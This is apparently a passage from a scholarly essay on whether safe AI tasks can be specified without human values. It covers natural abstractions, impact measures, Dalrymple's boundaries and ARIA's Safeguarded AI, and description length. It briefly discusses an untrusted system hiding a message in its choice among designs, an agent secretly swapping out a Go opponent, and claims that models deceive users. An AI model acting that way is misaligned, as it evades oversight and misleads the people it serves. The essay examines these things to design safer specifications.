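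For the other direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ alone must determine her variable. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too, which gives the redundancy condition.

### A thousand flips of a biased coin

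Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and splits the record into two halves of 500. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each half will usually have between 330 and 370 heads. Mediation holds exactly, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first. Someone who doesn't know the bias but sees 350 heads in the first half would expect about 350 in the second.

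Redundancy holds only roughly. The estimate from each half is typically within about two percentage points of the true bias, so if Alice rounds to the nearest whole per cent, the two halves will seldom give her the same figure. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent makes them agree much more often, but it weakens mediation. A first half with 370 heads also rounds to 70%, yet it suggests that the bias is a little higher than 70% and that the second half will therefore have more than 350 heads. No rounding is perfect, so a natural latent for this coin has to allow for some error.

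Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for an even coarser summary, the median, which here records whether heads or tails came up more often. They use two batches of 1,000 flips and start by treating every bias as equally likely. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit if heads and tails were equally likely to be the majority. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Splitting 1,000 flips into two batches of 500 gives about 0.08 bits by the same method. The theorem's general bound adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in a batch of 1,000.

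A tank of well-mixed salt water behaves much like the coin. Its salt concentration can be measured from a cupful taken at either end, and once the concentration and temperature are known, examining one cupful further adds almost no information about the other. Someone could therefore ask a purifier to bring the salt below half a gram per litre without relying on anyone's purposes to explain the words. Any system that fully explains what the two cupfuls have in common must have variables that determine the concentration, even if it has no word for concentration.

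Tap water samples from kitchens across a town share the composition of the town's supply, which may well be a natural latent over those kitchens. Lead from one house's pipes is not a natural latent over the kitchens, because it doesn't show up next door, but it could be one over two glasses drawn from that house. What counts as natural therefore depends on how someone has divided the world into X₁ and X₂, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on a division. If they chose it because they care about one family's health, their purpose helped determine what counts as natural before they applied the theorem.

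The theorem also does not show that the agents will use natural latents at all, and some data have no interesting ones. Where they exist, Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited memory or bandwidth has a reason to store it.

### Symbols that follow from skills

Categories can also come from what the machine can do, without consulting human ends. George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez developed this approach in papers from 2014 and 2018. According to the summary in Konidaris's *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015), their main result is that an agent's skills determine the right abstract representation for planning with those skills.

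Each skill has a set of states in which it works and a set of states it can produce. A plan to do A and then B is sound if B works in every state that A can produce. A planner can check plans by comparing these sets, so it needs symbols for them and no others. Suppose a purifier can fill its tank when the tank is empty, and can boil or drain the tank when it is full. Its planner needs symbols for "empty" and "full", and perhaps one for "hot". It doesn't need a symbol for lead, because no skill depends on lead or changes it. If an engineer adds a filter that clogs in hard water, the planner also needs a symbol for hardness.

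This explains well where some neutral vocabulary comes from. Anything that lifts blocks off a table from above would need the symbol "clear". But the purifier's symbols depend on the list of skills, and somebody usually wrote that list. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a long line of research on learning symbols for a predefined set of skills. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), a robot instead learns skills from symbols supplied in advance, such as one for an empty hand. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* produces both the symbols and the skills from demonstrations, so whoever gives the demonstrations decides what is worth doing.

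*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) comes closest to removing the human choice. Its robotic system discovers its own goals and learns its own skills, and the 2018 procedure then builds symbols from those skills. Somebody still designed the robot's body and its rule for picking goals, though these choices reveal much less about human wishes than a list of household chores does. However, the resulting symbols may not include anything a user wants to ask for; for example, a robot that has taught itself to push and stack cups has no symbol for a clean cup.

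### What neural networks have in common

If the world supplies categories, separately trained neural networks should arrive at similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, the models' measures of similarity between items become more alike.

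Their test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, then the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the proportion of items that appear in both lists. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) got 0.135 for one pair of models on this set, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They then enlarged the set to 15 million items, and the score fell to 0.008.

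The larger set gives each model closer matches to choose from. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle, and both models find it. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues kept the lists at 1% of the set's size as it grew, the score held steady. They conclude that the two types of model share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

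*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger set, which makes the test stricter. That seems right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two vision models, or two language models, kept much more of their agreement on the same enlarged sets.

Other researchers doubt the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide networks can get high similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated, and that deep ones have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairings to see what scores chance would produce. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items they placed near each other. *Convergence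 Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Random networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from something else, such as a shared architecture or the measure itself.

Two papers from November 2026 are more favourable to the hypothesis. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* and found that better ones agree more with a vision model if the captions are clean and informative. The correlation between this agreement and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 on detailed captions written by people and 0.46 on noisier Wikipedia captions. On clean captions, some pairs of a vision model and a language model had neighbour scores above 0.3, compared with about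 0.5 for two models of the same type.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied how networks act on their representations by finding, for each word, the direction inside a network that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared the arrangement of these directions across 23 language models and found a similarity of 0.78 in the late layers, against 0.002 when they shuffled the words. They could also map directions from one network to another with a single rotation, fitted on some words and tested on others. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model trained only on text and added it to a second model that was processing a photograph of a dog, and the second model answered "elephant".

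The most surprising result here is that the method also worked on image classifiers that had never seen text. But those classifiers had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had chosen. All of this evidence has a similar problem, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. The networks may agree because the world has natural categories, or because people photograph and describe it in regular ways. A better test would use learners trained on data that people hadn't produced, selected or labelled.

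Coarse agreement on categories might be enough for a task language. A machine can tell ethanol from table salt without sharing people's finer distinctions, but it needs to share them to tell purified water from very weak tea.

### Green and grue

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a problem for anyone who expects data to pick out the right categories. Suppose an object is "grue" if it is green and was first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. (Goodman left the date open.) Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", although the first implies that emeralds dug up in 2031 will be blue.

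Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Goodman favoured "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make predictions about new cases, while nobody has used "grue" that way. If this history of human use is the only thing that favours "green", a machine needs some of that history to extend even a colour word as people do.

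A similar dispute arose in the comments on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 online essay. One commenter pointed out that colours which form a tight cluster in one coordinate system often don't in another, so natural clusters require a natural way of measuring similarity. A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids having to choose a measure of similarity, because relabelling the data without loss doesn't change how much information one part carries about another.

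This reply deals with strange vocabularies but not strange expectations. If Bob describes emeralds as grue or bleen and records when people examined them, he has relabelled the data, and Alice can translate. But if he really expects to see blue emeralds in 2031, he disagrees with Alice about the observations, and the theorem applies only to agents who agree about them. No amount of data from before 2030 can distinguish Alice's hypothesis from Bob's, although Wentworth has argued that enough data should overwhelm a learner's starting assumptions, for an extremely wide range of assumptions.

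"Green" may still suit a machine better for a reason that has nothing to do with human history. The machine's camera responds to the wavelength of light, not to when somebody first examined a stone, so a rule about green is simpler for it to apply. That would justify treating green as a natural category, but the category would then depend partly on the machine's sensors.

### Whether convergence comes from the world or the learners

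*Abstractions are not Natural* turns this dependence into a general objection, arguing that when two systems share a category, it is mainly because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the category "blue", and a system with unlimited memory may not need categories at all.

The essay's best example is a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel underneath it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If it has to keep its program short, it will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second player in the same world, with the same sensors and limits, differs only in its goal. It scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner 4 × 4 square, so it will form the categories "rim" and "middle" instead.

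The essay then argues that defenders of the hypothesis have two unattractive options. They can restrict it to systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, but that brings it close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical categories. Otherwise, they have to name an abstraction that still holds across changes in all of these.

One defender accepted in the comments that systems need to share most of an environment to converge on the same abstractions, but did not accept that they need similar senses or goals. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful categories as human abilities grew. On this view, an environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and reasoning that is correct and takes little computation has to use them. Weak or narrow agents use only some of these abstractions, and their senses and goals affect which ones.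 If highly capable, general-purpose agents with different goals failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis.

This makes the hypothesis testable but less useful to designers of domain-restricted systems. These systems are deliberately narrow, so they may lack the natural categories their users want to mention.

Another defender proposed putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the first would learn "rim" and "middle" even though it has no use for them. By the same reasoning, a machine that operates among people would learn "chair" and "tap water". But it would learn them by predicting what people want, so it would have a human model.

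*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* falls between the two sides. It compares abstractions with body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike because they all had to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. But all three also have spines, and squid, which don't, evolved a different shape. Similarly, the essay predicts that learners will converge if they have similar data, pressures and designs, and diverge if one of these changes. Aliens would probably have concepts of arithmetic and solid objects. They would be more likely to have concepts of apples, money and promises if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

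Its main example is image classification. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs. But someone can add a barely noticeable pattern to a picture of an apple and make the classifier confidently identify it as a toaster. Researchers led by Stanislav Fort reduced this problem by training classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. To fool the new classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could understand. Turning a cloud into a mountain meant adding a dark outline and using the white parts as snow, and turning an elephant into a dinosaur meant making it green and giving it spikes.

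The photographs still came from the same world, so the improvement must have come from the way the classifiers handled them. This is fairly strong evidence that agreement on ordinary cases can hide a difference in categories. The difference matters most when a machine searches for extreme examples, because an image optimised for an ordinary classifier's "apple" category doesn't look like an apple to people. A purifier that searches through millions of new treatments for the "purest" result could run into the same problem.

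A commenter who favours natural abstractions replied that nearly every system faces the important pressures, which are to predict well and to save time and memory. If so, convergence that depends on those pressures is about as good as convergence that depends on the world alone. But the image classifiers were under some version of both pressures and ended up with toasters. A defender could say that the classifiers were not yet capable enough, which is reasonable but hard to test until someone specifies how capable a system has to be.

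### Natural things and natural values

Even if the hypothesis is true, the things people care about may be natural abstractions while human values themselves are not. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that he doesn't care much about fluctuations in quantum fields, but does care about his trousers, windows and trees. Everyday objects like these are the inputs to human values, and he thinks they are very likely natural abstractions. He once put the probability that both this and the hypothesis are true at about 70%, and later raised it to at least 85%. He is less certain that human values are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can vary a great deal between cultures, and he has not given a figure for this.

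Lead, bacteria and kidney damage may all be natural categories, but a system could learn them all without learning what people mean by "safe", which also depends on how much risk people will tolerate. The defender who thought the pressures on learners are nearly universal also guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of someone who describes the properties they want in a new material and asks how to make it. Natural categories may be all they need to state that request. But Wentworth pointed out that the person also wanted the system not to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process, and probably didn't think to mention it. "Earth" and "solar panel" are very natural categories, but in Wentworth's view the list of natural things the person would need to mention is endless.

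## The view that a safe and worthwhile task can be stated without human values

A short rule could replace Wentworth's endless list if it covered everything on it. A rule against making large changes to the Earth, for example, would forbid covering it in solar panels, along with most of the other side effects that the person who wanted the new material forgot to mention. Some AI safety researchers hope that a few rules like this, added to a plain description of the task, would be enough. On this view, a specification can leave out most of human morality because it only has to prevent disasters and get one job done.

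### Why "any impact" may be simpler than "bad impact"

A huge set can be easier to describe than one of its members. One sentence can describe a library that contains every possible book of 500,000 characters written with 32 symbols. But picking out a single book could take 2.5 million bits, because each character takes 5 bits.

In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) applies similar reasoning to side effects. "Impact on everything people care about" is complicated, but it is part of "impact on everything", which may be much simpler. If a machine keeps its total impact small, its impact on what people care about stays small too. Yudkowsky finds it easy to imagine aliens with quite different minds inventing a measure of impact that people would also consider safe. Yudkowsky, who wrote the burning-building story and thought a safe wish must include all of human morality, thus allowed that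 a machine might avoid disasters without learning all of it.

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world, and a designer would subtract that score from the machine's reward. The obvious formulas give every action the same enormous score, so the penalty has no effect on which action the machine chooses. One such formula counts the particles an action affects, but even a one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Adding up how far the particles move has the same problem, because the weather is chaotic and a sneeze today could eventually rearrange the atmosphere. Yudkowsky suggests counting only the causal processes worth modelling on a large scale, but somebody then has to specify which processes those are.

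Useful tasks create a further problem because they are meant to change something. *low impact*, a reference page on the same idea, considers a machine that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The machine might cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the yearly death rate unchanged. The designer could exempt all consequences of the cure from the impact measure, but that would also permit a cure that replicates and consumes the biosphere. A rule that exempts only the consequences people would welcome seems to need the information about values that the designer was trying to leave out. As a fallback, the machine could list the largest effects of its plan and ask its operators about each one, so that the operators supply the values and the measure only has to find the effects.

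### Measuring what the machine could still do

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures an action's impact by how it changes what the machine could achieve afterwards, rather than by its effects on the world. Using up resources makes other goals harder to reach and gaining power makes them easier, and both count as impact. Making one paperclip leaves plenty of energy for other projects, so it has much less impact than turning the planet into paperclips.

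In this method, a utility function u gives each history of the machine's actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. Q_u is the best expected score the machine could get if it started pursuing u from that point on. The penalty for an action a is

Penalty(a) = Σ w_u × |Q_u(doing nothing) − Q_u(a)|

The sum runs over a set of auxiliary goals, which the machine never actually pursues, and w_u is the weight of each goal. Turner's original version includes every computable utility function and gives it a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program, so simpler goals count for more. For a single action, the machine then maximises

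reward − Penalty(a) / (N × ImpactUnit)

ImpactUnit is the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and N is the number of such impacts the designer allows. In a longer plan, the machine receives a penalty for each action.

Turner proved that if an action changes how well the machine can pursue its own goal, it also changes how well the machine could pursue at least one other goal. Any action that helps the machine therefore incurs some penalty, as long as the penalty is summed over every goal. The theorem doesn't establish how large the penalty has to be.

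Suppose a purifier can remove lead from a tank of water by trapping it in a cartridge or by flushing it into a river. These invented numbers show how well the purifier could pursue three auxiliary goals afterwards:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Trap the lead | Flush the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the battery charged | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Keep spare cartridges | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Keep the river low in lead | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

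If each goal has a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for trapping the lead and 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62 for flushing it. Suppose clean water earns a reward of 1 and doing nothing earns 0. With an ImpactUnit of 0.01 and N = 20, the penalties are divided by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Trapping the lead then scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and flushing it scores 1 − 3.1 = −2.1, so the purifier traps the lead without having been told that lead harms anyone.

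### The designer's choices

The purifier behaves well here because somebody included the river among the auxiliary goals. Without that row, the penalty for flushing falls to 0.02 and the score for flushing rises to 0.9, so the purifier flushes the lead. Including every computable goal avoids having to choose among them, but then the weights depend on the programming language, since a goal that is short in one language may be long in another.

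Even a complete set of goals can leave things out, because each goal scores only what the machine does and observes. A purifier with no sensor in the river may not register any change there. One commenter gave Turner the example of an agent that plays Go online against a friend. The agent secretly replaces the friend with a simple program, but the screen still shows the friend's name. The agent has lost the ability to beat the friend, and nothing on the screen will reveal this. Turner replied that the goal should have included a check on who the opponent was. That would work, but someone has to decide what the machine should check.

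The designer also has to choose the baseline, the version of "doing nothing" against which the formula compares each plan. Suppose the dirty water will drain into the river if the purifier does nothing. The river row then starts at 0.35, and trapping the lead raises it to 0.95. Because the formula penalises improvements as heavily as damage, trapping now has a penalty of 0.75 and a score of −2.75, and flushing wins again with a score of 0.9. The budget also affects the choice, since with the original table and N = 10, both plans score below zero and the purifier does nothing.

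Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, developed a related measure called relative reachability, which penalises a machine for making states of the world harder to reach. She explained on AXRP in 2021 why such measures need a baseline. A machine rewarded only for keeping options open has a reason to take away someone's sandwich, because eating the sandwich eliminates every option that involves it. Comparing the result with what would have happened without the machine removes that incentive, since the person would have eaten the sandwich anyway. But Krakovna warned that "doing nothing" is poorly defined outside simple simulations. A driverless car in motorway traffic, for example, can brake, coast or hold its speed, and it is unclear which of these counts as doing nothing.

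### Boundaries around people

A designer could prohibit a few changes that matter most instead of limiting every change. David Dalrymple (davidad) took this approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He wanted people and AI assistants to build a formal model of the world, and a trustworthy program to then check that a plan is safe within that model before anyone acts on it.

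His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is about what the program should check. It holds that there is a set of features, understandable to people, that give every possible course of events a score of zero or less. If all the scores are near zero, humanity very probably survives, and it is feasible to keep them there with technology that science could provide. The hypothesis places a property, Q, between two others:

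everything that humanity would endorse on ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

The arrows mean "implies". A world that satisfied all of human morality would also satisfy Q, but Q could be far smaller. Dalrymple compares this with protecting people's hearing, which requires keeping the sound below 80 decibels but doesn't require understanding music.

Dalrymple hoped to build Q from boundaries, using work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. One way to formalise a boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a thing from its surroundings. Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. A person's skin and senses play roughly this role. Violence and infection cross the boundary, so a system that kept everyone's boundaries intact would prevent both without needing a theory of what makes life good. Dalrymple also suggested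 scoring the world by its worst-off citizen, so that benefits to others could never make up for a violation. Somebody must still decide who counts as a citizen.

Dalrymple acknowledges that the proposed system could protect people from pandemics but probably couldn't ensure that they don't die of cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. A task language built on boundaries might therefore have no way to express a request for a cure.

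Providing clean water, one of the few constructive tasks that Dalrymple had in mind, is also difficult to specify. When someone drinks water containing lead, both the water and the lead cross their boundary. Allowing crossings that the person has agreed to would let cancer patients accept a drug, but it would not be enough to exclude the lead, because someone who drinks from a tap has agreed only to the water and nothing about the boundary shows this. The designer could list permitted substances, as in the earlier table of limits, or the system could predict what people would accept, but then it would have a model of humans.

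Q may also be long. Dalrymple wanted it not only to limit the worst harms but also to guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He answered the objection that people are bad at evaluating long formal statements by pointing out that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. This is a good argument that people could check a very long Q, but relying on it means giving up some of the hope that safety has a compact description.

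### Independence, safety and usefulness

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that an impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the machine do useful work. Getting two of these at once is easy. If the reward can't exceed 1, a penalty of 2 for every action except doing nothing makes each of those actions score −1 or less, so the machine never acts. This penalty requires no information about values and stops the machine from causing any catastrophe, but it also makes the machine useless. Removing the penalty makes the machine useful but unsafe. A measure that encoded all of human values might be both safe and useful, but it would not be independent of them. Shah used the penalty example to criticise a list of requirements that Turner had published, because the penalty met nearly all of them despite being useless.

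Shah's main argument uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had cared enormously about remaining better than machines at games, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. He asked how a measure could permit AlphaGo without some information about what people actually value.

Turner replied that human goals aren't like that, because real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals, whereas people who lose at Go can switch the machine off and carry on. He challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome with a low impact, and said nobody had yet found a goal that his method couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. He also thought it premature to call the problem impossible when he had worked on it for only two months, since similar beliefs had held the field back before.

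Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested that people might have a goal of this kind, such as never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. No later action could undo a violation. Turner doubted that this was one of people's basic goals, but agreed that his measure does nothing to prevent suffering inside a machine's own computations, which he called a separate problem. Treating it separately may be sensible, but it means the measure doesn't prevent every catastrophe.

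Shah tentatively suggested that designing an elder-care robot would be a troublesome task. The design might later help people build a dangerous AI system, so a strict impact measure would forbid it and a lax one might allow something catastrophic. Another commenter worried more about gradual disasters. People want AI systems to help them negotiate agreements and improve institutions, which are large changes. If the world slowly goes wrong while many systems do this work, the bad outcome might not involve more impact than the good one. Turner thought that limiting each system's impact would at least slow things down.

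They also disagreed about one way human preferences might enter indirectly. Turner expected his agent to avoid actions that would make people more or less likely to switch it off, so it would respond to their approval without a model of their values. Shah was fairly happy with this, but said the more the method relied on approval, the less independent of values it became. In 2020 Turner stopped endorsing his list of requirements, and he later added a warning that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals.

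By 2021 Krakovna largely agreed with Shah. She told AXRP that a measure that is both useful and independent of values is probably impossible. One of her examples, from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People wouldn't mind if the water was ordinary, but they might if it was special in some way, and a measure can't be used to distinguish the spills that matter without information about people's preferences. She thought designers could include preferences in how the measure represents the world or weights different options. This might not be easier than teaching a machine human values directly, but it would keep the instruction to avoid side effects in a separate part of the reward, where people could inspect it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the proposals and still described making low impact useful for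 safety as a goal for future research.

### What a proof would need

Shah said that he hadn't proved his claim, but one version of it has a short proof. Suppose an action is useful to people with one set of values and catastrophic to people with another. A measure that ignores values must treat the action the same way in both cases, so it either allows a catastrophe in one or blocks something useful in the other. So no measure that ignores values can be both safe and fully useful for every set of values that people might have had.

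Designers only need a measure that works for the values people actually have, and for that purpose Shah's claim is plausible but unproved. Whether it is true depends on what "independent" means. In principle, a committee could write an enormous table of permitted changes that happened to match what people can tolerate. The table could describe the changes entirely in terms of molecules and temperatures, but it would still depend on the committee's values, just as the table of limits for drinking water depends on values it doesn't mention.

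To exclude such tables, a proof would have to limit the length of the measure or the information its designers could use. It would also have to specify which outcomes are catastrophes, which tasks the machine must be able to do, and which worlds the measure must work in, and then show that every measure within those limits fails somewhere. Someone on Turner's side would need only one measure that succeeds, but would have to show that it prevents every catastrophe on the list. Failing to think of an exception isn't enough, as Shah pointed out during their exchange.

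### The position in 2026

The largest attempt to develop Dalrymple's approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. ARIA (2024) announced it with the aim of building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other systems within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years.

Dalrymple changed the programme's direction in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI models because general ones had improved faster than he expected. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids and waterworks. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) announced in April that Nora Ammann, who had helped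 to shape the programme from the start, had taken over from him. He became a technical adviser, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

The new programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. One type of specification the thesis describes is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Impact measures use the same baseline, and somebody still has to define "harmful". Ammann says that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk, and wants research on how the people affected should make those choices. The programme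 is therefore looking for good ways to collect human values beforehand, so that a program can check the result, rather than trying to write specifications without them.

Dalrymple's own views have moved further. In Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (January 2026), he argued that leading language models have grasped what it means to be good, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought. Gabriel Alfour replied that neither people nor language models have found a natural abstraction of good, and that models give contradictory moral answers when a question is phrased differently. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users, but thought they could understand goodness without reliably acting on it. By July he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022, as he told Cognitive Revolution's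 *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). Much of his evidence comes from long conversations with models, and he admits he can't pass it on. His optimism also depends on machines that understand people very well, so it does little to support keeping human values out of task specifications.

He still thinks an untrusted AI could do valuable work on narrow tasks. In the same interview, he described a factory that makes protective masks, where a proof would only have to show that the robots make masks and not, for example, drones. This is probably the best kind of example of a safe and worthwhile task that can be specified without describing human values, because instruments can measure a mask's shape and material.

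For harder problems, Dalrymple suggests specifications with exactly one correct answer, using perhaps fifty tiebreakers to eliminate the alternatives. If 1,024 designs were equally acceptable, an untrusted system could hide a 10-bit message in its choice among them, but with a single correct answer it has no choice. The tiebreakers can be arbitrary, such as preferring the design whose file comes first alphabetically, so they need not contain any information about people. He estimates that 5% to 12% of GDP could eventually rely on such solutions. However, a unique answer can still depend on human values. An ambulance timetable has a single best version only after someone has decided how to weigh a minute's delay in one district against a minute's delay in another.

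## How much information a worthwhile task must contain

A planner could send the timetable program the weight on a minute's delay, a single number, in about ten bits. The program also needs definitions of a district, an ambulance and a delay, which take far more. People who disagree about whether tasks can be free of human values often disagree about how much information a task requires and how much of it describes people. Yudkowsky expects a safe instruction to a very powerful machine to be as long as a description of human morality, while Dalrymple hoped that a much smaller set of conditions would be enough. Information theory provides a way to measure these lengths.

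### Measuring a description in bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it in a given language. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) uses a general-purpose programming language and defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), as roughly the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. No program can calculate K(x) for every x, so in practice people find upper limits by writing the shortest programs they can.

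The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Suppose x is a protein of 300 amino acids. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, so spelling out the chain takes about 300 × log₂ 20, or 1,300 bits. If y is a list of 20,000 human proteins that includes x, the program needs only x's position in the list, which takes about 14 bits.

These lengths depend on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. With a translator from Java to LISP attached, any Java program will run in LISP. The shortest LISP program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most an amount that depends on the translator but not on x. A translator from LISP to Java gives the reverse limit. This is the invariance theorem, and *On essentially conditional information inequalities* (2011) states a version for conditional complexity.

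However, the fixed amount can be very large. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone could choose a language in which the string "0" stands for a full account of a person's goals and reasoning. A translator from that language into Java would have to contain the whole account. The theorem is most useful for comparing very long strings, because the fixed amount is small relative to their length. An instruction to a machine may be only a few hundred bits long, so the choice of language can matter more than anything in the instruction.

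### Vocabulary and message

A sentence in the three-slot language takes 3 bits for the action, 5.6 for the object and 2.6 for the condition. The total is 11.2 bits, which is log₂ of 2,400. PURIFY tap-water SAFE can be this short because the definitions are in the interpreter, the software that applies the words. If T is the task and V is the vocabulary, including the tests behind the words, then

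K(T) ≤ K(V) + K(T | V) + c

where c is a constant. The inequality holds because one way to describe a task is to describe the vocabulary and then give the message. It also means that K(T | V) can't be much less than K(T) − K(V). If a task takes 10,000 bits to describe from scratch and the vocabulary contains only 2,000 bits, the message needs about 8,000.

A designer who removes information from the vocabulary therefore makes users put it back into their messages. Suppose SAFE stands for a table of limits on 90 contaminants, with 20 bits to identify each contaminant and 10 bits for its limit, or 2,700 bits in total. If the designer deletes SAFE to keep human values out of the language, users have to write the limits into each request, which grows from 11 bits to about 2,700. Counting both vocabulary and messages, the total hardly changes for a single request, but for a thousand requests it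 is about 14,000 bits with SAFE and 2.7 million without it. Vocabulary saves bits because many messages use it, but it doesn't reduce the information that any one task requires.

The size of a vocabulary doesn't show how much of it concerns people. Most of those 2,700 bits might identify chemicals, and only the choice of contaminants and limits reflects what people want to avoid. Mutual information measures the overlap between the vocabulary V and a full description of human values H: I(V : H) = K(V) + K(H) − K(V, H), where K(V, H) is the complexity of both together. A huge table of boiling points could share almost no information with H.

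To measure how much a large interpreter can shorten a message, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for short programs that make a language model perform well on a task. They did not count the model as part of a program's length. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. That model has 32 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each it takes up about 500 billion bits. The shortest programs were mostly compressed prompts with a few examples, which the model itself decompressed.

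Following instructions took more information. The pretrained models needed programs of slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores on a test of this ability. After developers had trained the models further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any improvement, because the models now contained much of the information that the programs had supplied. The further training included data for the same test, which may explain part of the change. All these figures are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also had no good way to estimate how long the programs would have to be without a model, so they couldn't calculate how many bits a model saves.

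### Short sentences as guesses about the user

A machine that reads a stream of bits has to know where each instruction ends. One solution is a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. With the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, a machine can split 0111100 only into 0, 111, 10 and 0. The Kraft inequality says that the lengths l₁, l₂, … of the codewords in such a code must satisfy

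2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1

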